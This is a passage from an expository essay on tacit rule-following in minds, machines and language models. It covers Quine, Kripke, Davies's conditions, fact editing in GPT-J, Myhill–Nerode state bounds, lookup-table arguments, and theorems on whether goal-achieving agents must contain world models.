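If a rule can guide a system's behaviour without being written down inside it, we need some other way to say which rule is guiding it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers have tacit knowledge of a grammar, a system of rules that guides their speech although they can't state it. Quine distinguished behaviour that merely *fits* a rule from behaviour that a rule *guides*. A falling stone fits the law of gravity, but the law doesn't guide it the way a textbook rule guides a student who is thinking about the rule. He pointed out that two different grammars can permit exactly the same sentences. A speaker's behaviour then fits both grammars, so fit alone can't determine which one guides the speaker.

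Suppose one grammar defines a laugh as "ha", or "ha" followed by a laugh, and another defines it as "ha", or a laugh followed by "ha". Both permit "ha", "ha ha", "ha ha ha" and so on, and nothing else. But the first builds "ha ha ha" by adding "ha" before "ha ha", while the second adds it after. A recording that gave us only the sequence of syllables, however long, could not be evidence for one grammar over the other.

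Chomsky answered that linguists have other evidence, such as how children acquire a language and what mistakes speakers make. He argued in *Knowledge of Language* (1986) that even facts about Japanese can bear on the grammar of English, because children start with the same inborn capacity whichever language they learn. If two theories still fit all this evidence equally well, linguistics is in the same position as any other science with too little evidence.

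I think Chomsky is right that evidence can include more than the list of permitted sentences. Cummins gives an example from appliance repair. A novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and has to infer from this that the plug needs checking. An expert just checks the plug. Both end up checking it, but the novice should be slower and prone to different errors. Chomsky's answer doesn't explain what, inside the speaker, makes one grammar the guide.

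Saul Kripke raised a related problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you always meant another function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. Your past answers can't refute the sceptic, because plus and quus agree on all 3,249 pairs of numbers from 0 to 56. Perhaps you were following an instruction to count out two heaps and then count them together, but the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count", and the regress starts again. You also can't appeal to your disposition to answer 125. You have no dispositions to add numbers too long to think about, and the dispositions you do have include mistakes.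 Someone who regularly forgets to carry is adding badly, not computing some other function correctly.

Kripke says that a machine doesn't help either, because it is finite and can break down, and only its designer's intentions determine which of its outputs count as malfunctions.

Quine's rival grammars always predict the same behaviour, but plus and quus give different answers to 68 + 57, so a tester can tell them apart by giving a machine that sum. However many sums the tester tries, though, some quus-like rule with a higher threshold will fit the results. Examining the machine's internals can help more. A circuit that handles every column of digits in the same way has no part that detects numbers of 57 or more, which a quus machine needs. This shows what the machine will do while it works properly, but it doesn't answer Kripke's question about what makes 125 the *correct* answer. For the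 hospital's software, the hospital's rule sets the standard of correctness, though people may still argue about what the hospital meant by it.

### Davies's three conditions

In 1990, Martin Davies published three conditions on what must be inside a system for it to have tacit knowledge of one rule rather than another that fits its behaviour equally well. Budding explains them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

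*Semantic description* requires that the network's inputs and outputs mean something. We can then group them by meaning. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" belong in the same group.

The main condition, *causal systematicity*, is that input-output pairs that share a pattern of meaning must also share a causal explanation. For example, a single component, which Davies calls a causal common factor, should lead the network to output "Paris" for all the Eiffel Tower sentences, and another should lead it to output "Berlin" for all the Brandenburg Gate sentences.

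*Syntactic structure* connects the other two. All the Eiffel Tower inputs must share some physical property that makes them engage the same component. "Syntactic" here refers to the properties of an input that determine its effects, rather than to grammar. In the same way, the shape of a key determines which locks it opens.

Gareth Evans, whose work Davies built on, illustrated the difference that a common factor makes. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is bald". Two speakers understand all 100 sentences. One has learned each sentence separately and has 100 separate dispositions. The other has a component for each name and each predicate, 20 in all, and a way of combining them.

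Suppose an injury destroys the second speaker's component for "John". That speaker loses ten sentences at once, whereas the first speaker would lose only one if an injury destroyed a single disposition. The speakers also learn differently. If both learn a new name from the sentence "Mary is bald", the speaker with components can then understand the other nine sentences about Mary, and the other speaker cannot. So even when a list of 100 rules and a system of 20 describe exactly the same behaviour, there can be a fact about which of them describes the speaker's internal structure. This is a good answer to Quine, although it doesn't distinguish between rule systems that call for the same components in the same arrangement. It's doubtful that such systems differ in more than wording.

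The test must exclude factors that also affect unrelated behaviour. Unplugging a computer changes all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, but its power supply is not tacit knowledge of where the tower is. Budding therefore expects a common factor to be involved in all the transitions of one type and in no others. The aggressive chess program fails this test for early queen moves because its scoring method affects all its other moves too.

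### Whether networks meet the conditions

Davies denied that networks with distributed representation have tacit knowledge. Such a network represents each item as a pattern of activity over many units, and Paul Smolensky had argued that the pattern varies with context. For example, the pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Davies concluded that the coffee inputs needn't have any property in common, so nothing ensures that they engage the same component. The inputs therefore fail the syntactic condition, which means the network isn't causally systematic.

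This inference is too quick, because different patterns can still have a property in common. For example, a unit that turns on when at least two of its three inputs are active will turn on for the patterns 110, 101 and 011. No single input is active in all three patterns, but each pattern has a total of two. Davies could reply that this makes common properties too easy to find, since even the entries in a look-up table that give the same answer share the property of giving that answer. But his strict version also has an odd result, because it puts a network that treats similar cases similarly in the same class as a table that stores every case separately.

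Budding relaxes the condition. In her view, it is enough for a language model to place inputs with similar meanings near one another, so that the same mechanism can process them. She attributes this placement to the embedding layer, which turns each token into a long list of numbers, or vector, and gives words with similar meanings similar vectors.

I doubt that the embedding layer can do this much. In a standard language model, it gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs, and later layers add context. So the word "coffee" does have the kind of constant property that Davies asked for at the input. But "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark on the Champ de Mars" share few tokens, and the model can connect them only in later layers. Budding also cites studies in which vectors at various stages of processing reflect meaning and topic, and these support her case better than the embedding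 layer does.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar vectors. They argue that a network can appear to follow an abstract rule when it is only responding in similar ways to inputs with similar embeddings. In their view, a truly abstract rule needs a memory that stores the rule separately from information about the particular input. They take this view from the cognitive scientists Randy Gallistel and Adam King, who doubt that neural networks can store the two separately.

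The two positions are compatible, because they concern different kinds of rule. Requests for addresses resemble one another in meaning, so a network could use nearness to recognise them. Nearness in meaning doesn't help with "Report whether any word occurs twice", which applies equally to lists of fruit and lists of kings, because the positive cases share a form. This fits T5's failure at repetition detection, described earlier. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues also found that T5 coped with unfamiliar words much better when it had to write out a sequence, such as by copying or reversing it, than when it had to classify one. They suggest that the network acts as a processor in these tasks and uses the text it reads and writes as its memory, in which case it would be part of a symbolic system without being one itself.

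### Editing a fact

For causal systematicity, Budding relies on the edit mentioned earlier, in which Meng and colleagues made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. GPT-J is a language model that is small and old by present standards. The tower's location can serve as a simple test case, even though it is a fact and not a rule of conduct, because many different prompts call for the same answer.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model retrieves the fact. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer answered correctly, then restored the original values at one place after another to see which restorations brought back the right answer. This method, which they call causal tracing, pointed to the middle layers, and to a part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron. They think of this part as a store of keys and values. The activations for "Eiffel Tower" are a key,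 and the store returns a value that contains information about the tower, such as its location.

Next they changed the store. Let *W* be the matrix of weights that turns a key *k* into the value *Wk*. To make the tower's key *k*\* return a new value *v*\*, one that leads to "Rome", they added a correction to the weights:

$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk^*)\,u^{\top}, \qquad u^{\top}k^* = 1$$

Multiplying the edited matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The edit shifts the value for any other key *k* by the correction (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) times *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*k*, so the closer *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*k* is to zero, the less the edit affects other facts. Meng and colleagues chose *u* to keep this shift small for typical keys. If *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*k* for the Louvre were 0.3, the Louvre's value would shift by three-tenths of the correction, which could make some answers about it wrong.

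The edit used a single prompt, but it carried over to most paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding also describes an edit that puts the tower in Berlin, after which the model writes that a person walking there passes the Brandenburg Gate. A common factor should produce roughly this pattern. Budding concludes that there is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in some language models.

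Hase and colleagues later found that edits work about as well outside the layers that causal tracing picks out. This isn't very surprising, because information passes through several layers on its way to the output, and an edit at any of them can change the result. A successful edit at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact there.

The relabelled letter also raises doubt about whether there was a common factor before the edit. Suppose a network has learned a separate "Paris" response for each of a thousand prompts, all of which contain the words "Eiffel Tower". An edit that responds to those words by pushing the output strongly towards "Rome" could change all thousand answers, even though no single component had produced the old ones. The edit would have created a common factor. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the prompts share some property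 to which one component can respond, which is Davies's syntactic condition, but weaker evidence that one component produced the answers before the edit.

A better test would be to disable a component without replacing it, as with the hospital's switch. If the model then couldn't give the tower's location, however the question was worded, but lost nothing else, its earlier answers very probably had a common cause. If it still answered "Paris", the result would be harder to interpret, because several layers of a network often do similar work, as Budding notes, and another layer might have taken over.

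## What any device must store to follow a rule

Disabling a component can show what one particular network contains. Mathematicians have also proved what a device of any design must contain to follow a given rule without error. These results are exact, but they show that the device must contain less than one might hope.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, concerns a device that reads a string of symbols one at a time and can't go back. The device's *state* is everything inside it that can affect what it does next, including anything it has recorded. When the string ends, the device accepts or rejects it based on that state. Here, a rule divides all possible strings into those to accept and those to reject.

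The singer who got stuck in "Frère Jacques" had only one state for the note C, although C had to lead to three different notes. The theorem generalises that failure. Two beginnings are *separable* if some continuation makes one acceptable and the other unacceptable. *Automata, languages, and grammars* (Moore, 2019) uses the rule "accept strings with no two *b*s in a row". The beginnings *aa* and *ab* are separable because adding *b* to *ab* breaks the rule, but adding it to *aa* does not. No continuation separates *aa* from *ba*.

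A device that never makes a mistake must be in different states after any two separable beginnings. To see why, suppose it were in the same state after *u* and after *v*, and let *w* be a continuation that separates them. What the device does from then on depends only on that state and on *w*. Writing σ(*x*) for the state after reading *x*, we have

$$\sigma(u) = \sigma(v) \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma(uw) = \sigma(vw)$$

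So the device gives *uw* and *vw* the same verdict, but the rule requires different ones, so one verdict is wrong. Making random choices wouldn't help, because any state the device could reach after both *u* and *v* would leave some chance of error on *uw* or *vw*.

Two beginnings belong to the same class if no continuation separates them. The device needs at least one state for each class, and one is enough because the current class and the next symbol determine the next class. If no continuation separates *u* from *v*, none separates them after the same symbol is added to each.

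### Counting 1s in threes

Take the rule "accept if the number of 1s is divisible by three". All that matters about a beginning is the remainder when we divide its number of 1s by three. If two beginnings have the same remainder, any continuation changes both remainders equally, so nothing separates them. If one remainder is 0 and the other isn't, stopping there separates them. Remainders 1 and 2 become 2 and 0 after one more 1, which separates those too. There are therefore exactly three classes, and this is the smallest machine that follows the rule:

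| Remainder so far | After a 0 | After a 1 | Verdict if the string ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | reject |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | reject |

A single on-off unit has only two states, so the device needs at least two such units, which have four states between them.

A device can check whether the number of 1s in a string is divisible by three without storing a sentence about division. A wheel with three notches is enough, if each 1 turns it by one notch and each 0 leaves it in place. The wheel's position tracks the remainder, and the same mechanism produces the verdict on every string, so the wheel represents the rule tacitly.

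A wheel with six notches that accepts at notches 0 and 3 would follow the same rule with three more states than it needs. As Moore shows, the states of any larger machine that follows the rule fall into groups, one for each class, and merging each group gives the smallest machine. Someone who knew the grouping could therefore work out the remainder from the complete state of any correct device. The smallest machine is also unique, apart from the names of its states. This partly answers Quine's worry about rival rules that fit the same behaviour, because behaviour determines how the smallest machine moves from state to state, though not how its states are built.

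A limit on the number of states also makes testing more powerful. One of Moore's exercises is to show that if two machines with *m* and *n* states ever disagree, they disagree on some string shorter than *mn* symbols. Suppose an inspector establishes that a device has at most ten states. If it agrees with the three-notch wheel on all of the about one billion strings shorter than 30 symbols, it agrees with the wheel on every string. The ten-state limit rules out a quus-like device that changes its behaviour at the millionth symbol, because counting that far takes at least a million states.

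### Short rules that need a lot of memory

The number of states needed has little to do with how long the rule is. "Accept if the hundredth symbol from the end is *b*" is a short rule, but the string could end at any point, so the device must always store the last hundred symbols. Any two different blocks of a hundred symbols are separable, because adding the right number of symbols to both puts a place where they differ hundredth from the end. With two possible symbols, that makes 2<sup>100</sup> classes, so the device needs at least a hundred on-off units, and it uses all of them to remember the input.

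Some rules need infinitely many states. For example, "accept if there are as many *a*s as *b*s" requires the device to track the difference between the two counts, which has no limit. So no finite device can follow this rule on strings of every length. But if the strings are of limited length, the device needs little memory. For such rules, *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (2019) counts the classes among beginnings of up to *n* symbols. The difference can be any whole number from −*n* to *n*, which gives 2*n* + 1 classes. For a thousand symbols that is 2,001 states, which eleven on-off units can represent.

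### What it takes to store the rule itself

States hold information about the input. A separate argument concerns how much a device must store about the rule.

Suppose the maker of Bayle's singing animal wants to be able to set it to sing any score of a hundred notes, each chosen from eight. There are 8<sup>100</sup>, or 2<sup>300</sup>, such scores. If the adjustable part of the animal has *b* on-off settings, it has 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible arrangements, and each arrangement produces one performance. So the animal needs at least 300 settings. In general, a system that must be able to follow any one of *M* different rules needs *b* bits of adjustable storage, where

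$$b \ge \log_2 M$$

It makes no difference whether the settings are pins on a cylinder, words in a file or the weights of a network.

This bound depends on how many rules the maker wants to choose from. Choosing among the eight rules of the form "the number of 1s is divisible by *k*", with *k* from 2 to 9, takes only three bits. A system that can be set to follow *any* yes-or-no rule about strings of ten bits needs 1,024 bits, one for each string's answer. A toy animal that only sings "Frère Jacques" needs no adjustable storage, because its maker can build the tune into its fixed parts.

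To get a bound for a single rule, we have to count the fixed parts too. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave his name to the standard measure. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a behaviour *f*, written *K*(*f*), is the length of the shortest program that produces it in some chosen programming language. Let *D* be a complete description of a device that produces *f*, covering both its wiring and its settings. Then

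$$K(f) \le |D| + c$$

where |*D*| is the length of the description and *c* is a constant. The proof is to write a simulator, a program that takes a description of any such device and works out what the device would do. Joining the simulator to *D* gives a program for *f*, and the shortest program can't be longer than that. The constant *c* is the simulator's length plus a little for the joining, and it is the same for every device that the simulator covers. So a full description of a device can't be much shorter than the shortest program for what the device does.

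Most scores have no short program. Fewer than 2<sup>290</sup> programs are shorter than 290 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2<sup>300</sup> scores have a program that short. Bayle's estimate of the equipment a soul would need is therefore about right for almost all possible scores, though not for most of the tunes people sing.

The inequality is hard to apply to a particular rule because no general procedure can compute *K*(*f*). The length of any program that produces the behaviour is an upper bound on *K*(*f*), but we usually can't prove that no shorter program exists.

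### Tables and procedures

A lookup table with a verdict for every ten-bit string has 1,024 entries, and one for every 100-bit string has about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The same three-notch wheel works for both lengths.

*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) makes the same comparison for addition. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person could look up each sum in a book that is one giant table, where the first number gives the chapter, the second the section, and so on down twenty levels to the printed answer. This book would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The person could also use a pamphlet that contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for adding the columns from right to left and carrying.

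Levesque argues that someone who memorises the pamphlet really can add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't realise that the symbols are numbers. With small changes, the pamphlet would also work for lists of more than twenty numbers, which the giant table doesn't cover.

The pamphlet also contains a table, so a system can use a table and still follow a rule. A variant with a table for pairs of two-digit numbers adds in base 100. The important difference is whether the system reuses entries in different problems. The pamphlet's entry for 7 + 5 helps to produce an enormous number of different sums, but each entry in the giant table produces only one.

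Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a conversation using a lookup table. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a large team could in principle list all those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. The machine stores this list. Each time someone types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would reply sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays well against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

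The machine couldn't physically exist, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block discusses a rough estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup>, and replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that even with strict limits on length and vocabulary, a person could type about 10<sup>367</sup> different things in a single turn. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that computability theory doesn't rule out the table, since it is finite, and that the obstacle is its size, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A much smaller program might do the same job, and if the brain is an efficient computer, such a program already exists.

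Such a table only lists the rule's consequences, like the patchwork in the hospital example. The simpler rule about 1s shows why. If the three-notch wheel sticks at notch 2, it wrongly rejects every ten-bit string with three, six or nine 1s, but changing one entry in the table of 1,024 verdicts changes only that verdict. The entries also don't determine which rule they are consequences of, since countless rules agree on ten-bit strings and differ on longer ones.

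Yet the table machine satisfies the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If it works through its ten symbols by moving down a branching tree, as one version of Block's machine does, each beginning leads to a different point in the tree. That point determines the remainder because it determines the entire beginning, but no part of the machine uses the remainder. The theorem therefore guarantees that the information is present, but not that a common mechanism uses it.

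McDermott objects that Block's table needn't record anyone's thoughts. If a program could simulate Aunt Bertha's mind, an automatic procedure could convert that program into the table, and in his view the table would be just as intelligent as the program. Whether or not he is right, such a conversion can destroy a tacit representation. Someone could use the wheel to fill in all 1,024 verdicts and then throw the wheel away. The rule would have guided how the table was made but not how it later operates. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) similarly describes using a huge table as mere routing, because all the computation went into the table beforehand.

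McDermott also points out that a computer simulating a person for an hour would almost certainly never be in the same state twice. A diagram of everything it could do in that hour would branch like Block's tree, even if a few mechanisms produced all of its behavior. The wheel's diagram would branch in the same way if we attached a clock to it, because the clock reading would make every state new. A diagram of states and transitions therefore can't show whether a device is a patchwork, and an inspector has to find out which parts produce the transitions.

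### How far the bounds reach

All this assumes that the device is right about every string. A device that is nearly always right may need to store far less. For example, the rule "reject if fifty 1s occur in a row" requires 51 states, one for each current run of 1s from zero to 49 and one for strings that have already broken the rule. A device that accepts everything needs one state, and it is wrong about roughly two in every 100 trillion random strings of a hundred bits. A system can therefore score almost perfectly while storing nothing about a rule that applies only to rare cases.

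The bounds also require an exact rule. To count the classes for "Never give out a patient's address", someone must first decide what counts as giving one out, in every possible wording. For simple rules, the bounds are tiny compared with the size of a modern network, so an inspector learns almost nothing from knowing that a network with billions of weights must have at least three states.

Even large bounds don't make the stored information easy to find. A device could store two numbers modulo 3. The first is how many symbols it has read, and the second is that count plus how many 1s it has read. Subtracting the first from the second, modulo 3, gives the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 3. But if the strings are random and vary enough in length, you can learn almost nothing about the remainder from either number alone. More elaborate codes could hide the remainder much better,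 and the device would still satisfy the theorem.

The theorem is least informative about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When a transformer processes a new token, it can draw on stored activations for all the earlier ones, up to a maximum length, so it doesn't have to compress what it has read into a small state. Different beginnings therefore leave it in different states, as in Block's tree, whether or not it has computed anything about them. It could wait until the string ends to count the 1s and find the remainder. The theorem alone doesn't show that a model that predicts sequences, such as the moves in the board game Othello, keeps track of anything beyond the sequence itself, so *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) uses the theorem as the basis for a test of such models.

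## Whether an agent that reaches its goals must contain a model of its world

Unlike a device that only reads strings, an agent influences what it observes next, because its actions change its surroundings. It may therefore need to predict what those actions will lead to. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied control in machines and living things, made a strong claim of this kind in the title of a paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Critics say the paper proves less than its title claims. Other researchers have since proved related claims, some about much more capable agents.

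### What Conant and Ashby proved

Suppose a greenhouse controller checks the weather each morning and then chooses an action, such as opening the vents or running the heater. The weather and the action together determine the day's temperature. Conant and Ashby define the best controller as the one that makes the temperature most predictable, which means it minimises the temperature's entropy *H*, the measure of uncertainty defined earlier.

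A controller that opens the vents on some sunny days, giving 20°C, and keeps them shut on others, giving 30°C, could make the temperature more predictable by always doing the same thing on sunny days. So an optimal controller never needs more than one action for each kind of weather. Its actions can be a function of the weather, and Conant and Ashby call such a function a model.

The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is too strong even on these terms. Suppose opening the vents and lowering a blind both give exactly 20°C on sunny days. A controller that picks between them at random regulates perfectly, but its action isn't a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby set such controllers aside as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore covers only some good regulators.

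Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the function from states to actions might give the same action in every state. The best controller for a deep cellar, for example, may do nothing whatever the weather, so its "model" of the weather would be a constant. I think this objection is the more serious, because even a function that isn't constant is only a list of responses. A rule such as "if it's sunny, open the vents" doesn't specify how hot the greenhouse would get with the vents shut.

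### Cancelling a steady hum

Control engineers have a more precise result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. As Ruffini (2025) summarises it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, under certain conditions a controller can perfectly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

Suppose an electrical transformer hums steadily, and a loudspeaker has to silence the hum at a listener's ear. The controller's only input is a microphone at the ear, which picks up whatever sound is left. A controller that plays a sound in proportion to what is left can reduce the hum but never cancel it. If it did, the microphone would pick up nothing, the controller would stop playing, and the hum would return. To maintain silence, the controller has to keep producing the opposite of the hum while receiving no input.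 It therefore needs its own oscillator, running at the hum's frequency. Feedback from the microphone can set the loudness and timing.

The oscillator can be very simple. If the hum has 50 cycles a second and the controller works in 300 steps a second, each value of the wave is the previous value minus the one before it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - x_{t-1}$$

If the first two numbers are 0 and 1, and each later number is the previous one minus the one before it, the sequence is 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and then repeats. So a controller that stores two numbers and subtracts one from the other contains a model of the hum but no information about the transformer's coils.

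The classical principle applies to linear systems, in which the effect of two inputs together is the sum of their separate effects. Ruffini notes that comparable results for other systems need further assumptions. The argument about the hum also depends on the microphone's position. With a second microphone next to the transformer, the controller could pick up the pattern of the hum and invert it as it arrived, so it wouldn't need an oscillator. It would still have to allow accurately for how the sound changes on its way to the ear.

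### Brooks's case for doing without a model

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the room whenever it needs to doesn't have to store a description of it, and Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could come from loops of sensing and acting.

One of the vehicles that Valentino Braitenberg imagined in the 1980s has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, which steers the vehicle left, towards the lamp. The vehicle finds the lamp wherever you put it, although nothing inside the vehicle predicts anything.

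Richens and colleagues accept that progress in AI has largely supported Brooks. Many successful agents are *model-free*, meaning their designers train them to act well without building in a model that predicts the effects of actions. But there is growing evidence that some of these agents learn such a model anyway.

Brooks's argument works best when the agent can sense what it needs at the moment it acts. Braitenberg's vehicle would have no basis for choosing between a short route through a door that often sticks and a long route that is always clear, because it can't sense how often the door sticks.

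### Every regulator has a model, but it may be trivial

Virgo and colleagues try to reconcile Conant and Ashby's claim with examples like Braitenberg's. They ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, rather than whether the regulator resembles that environment.

Take a heater that is either on or off. While it is on, the room warms by one degree per step, and while it is off, the room cools by one degree per step. It switches off when its sensor reads 21°C and on when the sensor reads 18°C. If it starts on at 18°C, the heater is only ever on at 18, 19 or 20 degrees and off at 21, 20 or 19. Call this set of pairs *R*. No step leads out of *R*, so the room stays between 18°C and 21°C for ever. The observer can now assign a belief to each heater state *x*, namely the set of temperatures *y* that occur with it:

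$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

On this interpretation, a heater that is on "believes" the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees. The beliefs also update correctly. Someone who believed this and then read 21 on the sensor would conclude that the room was at 21 degrees, which is one of the temperatures the interpretation assigns to "off". The heater's beliefs are vaguer than that person's, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details. They prove that an agent can keep its world within acceptable limits if and only if an observer can interpret it in this way.

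Their theorem therefore applies to every regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its single belief, that the door is where it should be, never changes. They call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They don't yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is.

This repairs the theorem, but the repaired version implies very little about what is inside the regulator. The beliefs about the room change correctly because the observer knows that the heater warms the room by one degree per step, which is information the heater does not contain. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system.

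Ruffini offers a different repair, based on Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. A good regulator makes its world's output simpler. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the output's complexity falls when the regulator is working, compared with when it is off. The information that a world *W* and a regulator *R* share is

$$M(W{:}R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)$$

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together. Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable, and proves that the probability of any particular pair, given the output, is at most a constant times 2<sup>*M*−Δ</sup>. If a pair shares ten bits fewer than Δ, its upper limit is about a thousand times lower than if it shared Δ bits.

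The doorstop is a problem for this theorem too. Suppose wind moves a door in a pattern that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a rubber wedge holds the door still. If the wedge can be described in 50 bits, it can't share much more than 50 bits with anything. Given only that the door is still, Ruffini's formula makes this combination of wind and wedge extremely improbable, because a door in a place without wind would be a simpler explanation. But such wedges exist, and anyone who has seen the door swing without one knows that the simpler explanation is false. So the theorem gives us reason to suspect that a regulator shares information with what it regulates when we know little else, but it doesn't prove that the regulator must.

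### What Richens and colleagues prove

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can pursue many goals, anyone who can query it can work out how its world behaves.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. At each step it chooses one of at least two actions. The chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* is a fixed number, *P<sub>ss′</sub>(a)*, or *P* for short. The agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error.

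A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent has to achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The *depth n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's *policy* is how it chooses each action, based on the goal and what has happened so far. The agent has *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time where the best agent would succeed 80%.

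Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens on half of all pushes. The robot knows how the door behaves, and we want to find out by asking the robot. We set it a goal with two alternatives:

- flash a green light, then push the door 50 times and get through at most *k* times
- flash a red light, then push the door 50 times and get through more than *k* times.

After each push, the robot returns to the door. It can't change how often the door opens, so it can only choose the likelier alternative, and the colour of the light shows which one it chose. If *k* is 24, the robot has a 44% chance of getting through at most 24 times and a 56% chance of getting through more often, so an optimal robot flashes red. If *k* is 25, the percentages swap and it flashes green. We ask the question with different values of *k*, see that the robot switches at 25, and divide by 50 to get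 0.5. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete model of the building, without looking inside the robot or watching it push the door.

A robot with a failure rate above zero can sometimes choose the less likely alternative, which blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *P̂* still satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

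Each push takes two subgoals, getting to the door and getting the required result, and the light is one more, so 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101. For the sticky door and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.07$$

The bound is conservative. In this example, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 could switch at 25 only if the door's true probability were between about 0.485 and 0.515.

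Depth can make up for a lack of skill. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, has the same bound of 0.07 if it maintains that rate up to depth 901. But the bound is weak for rare events, which matters for any rule about rare accidents. If the door opens on one push in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without distinguishing an event that rare from an impossible one.

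Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then queried them about goals of various depths. At a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked well on average.

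However, those agents were all *model-based*. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether model-free agents contain one.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound gives no useful information about agents with only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that no other procedure would do better. They show that if an agent is optimal at every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action", knowing its policy does not narrow the possible values of any transition probability.

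This is because such an agent only has to compare actions. If it presses the left switch to light a lamp, we know that the left switch is at least as likely to work as the right one. But we can't tell how often either switch works, since both might work every time or neither might ever work. With longer goals, we can ask the agent to compare one success with several failures in a row, which lets us work out the probability itself.

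Comparisons are still information, though. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, count how much of it a policy carries. Their agent has a single fixed goal, to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward depends on the state it is in. Its policy is a list of one action for each state. With *N* states and *m* actions there are *m<sup>N</sup>* such lists. If we know nothing about the environment beforehand, each list is equally likely to be the best one, because relabelling the actions turns any list into any other. Learning which list is best therefore gives us

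$$\log_2 m^N = N \log_2 m \ \text{bits}$$

In an environment with 20 states and five actions, the theorem requires the policy to carry about 46 bits of information about the environment. That is very little of a full description, which consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. The 46-bit requirement applies even to an agent that cares only about its next reward, if it might start in any state. A plain list of 20 actions, one for each state, takes exactly as many bits to write down as the theorem requires, so the list carries all the required information. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form an internal model must take.

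### Chance, hidden states and average performance

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions but requires a failure rate below one half. It needs this limit because an agent that chose its light by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

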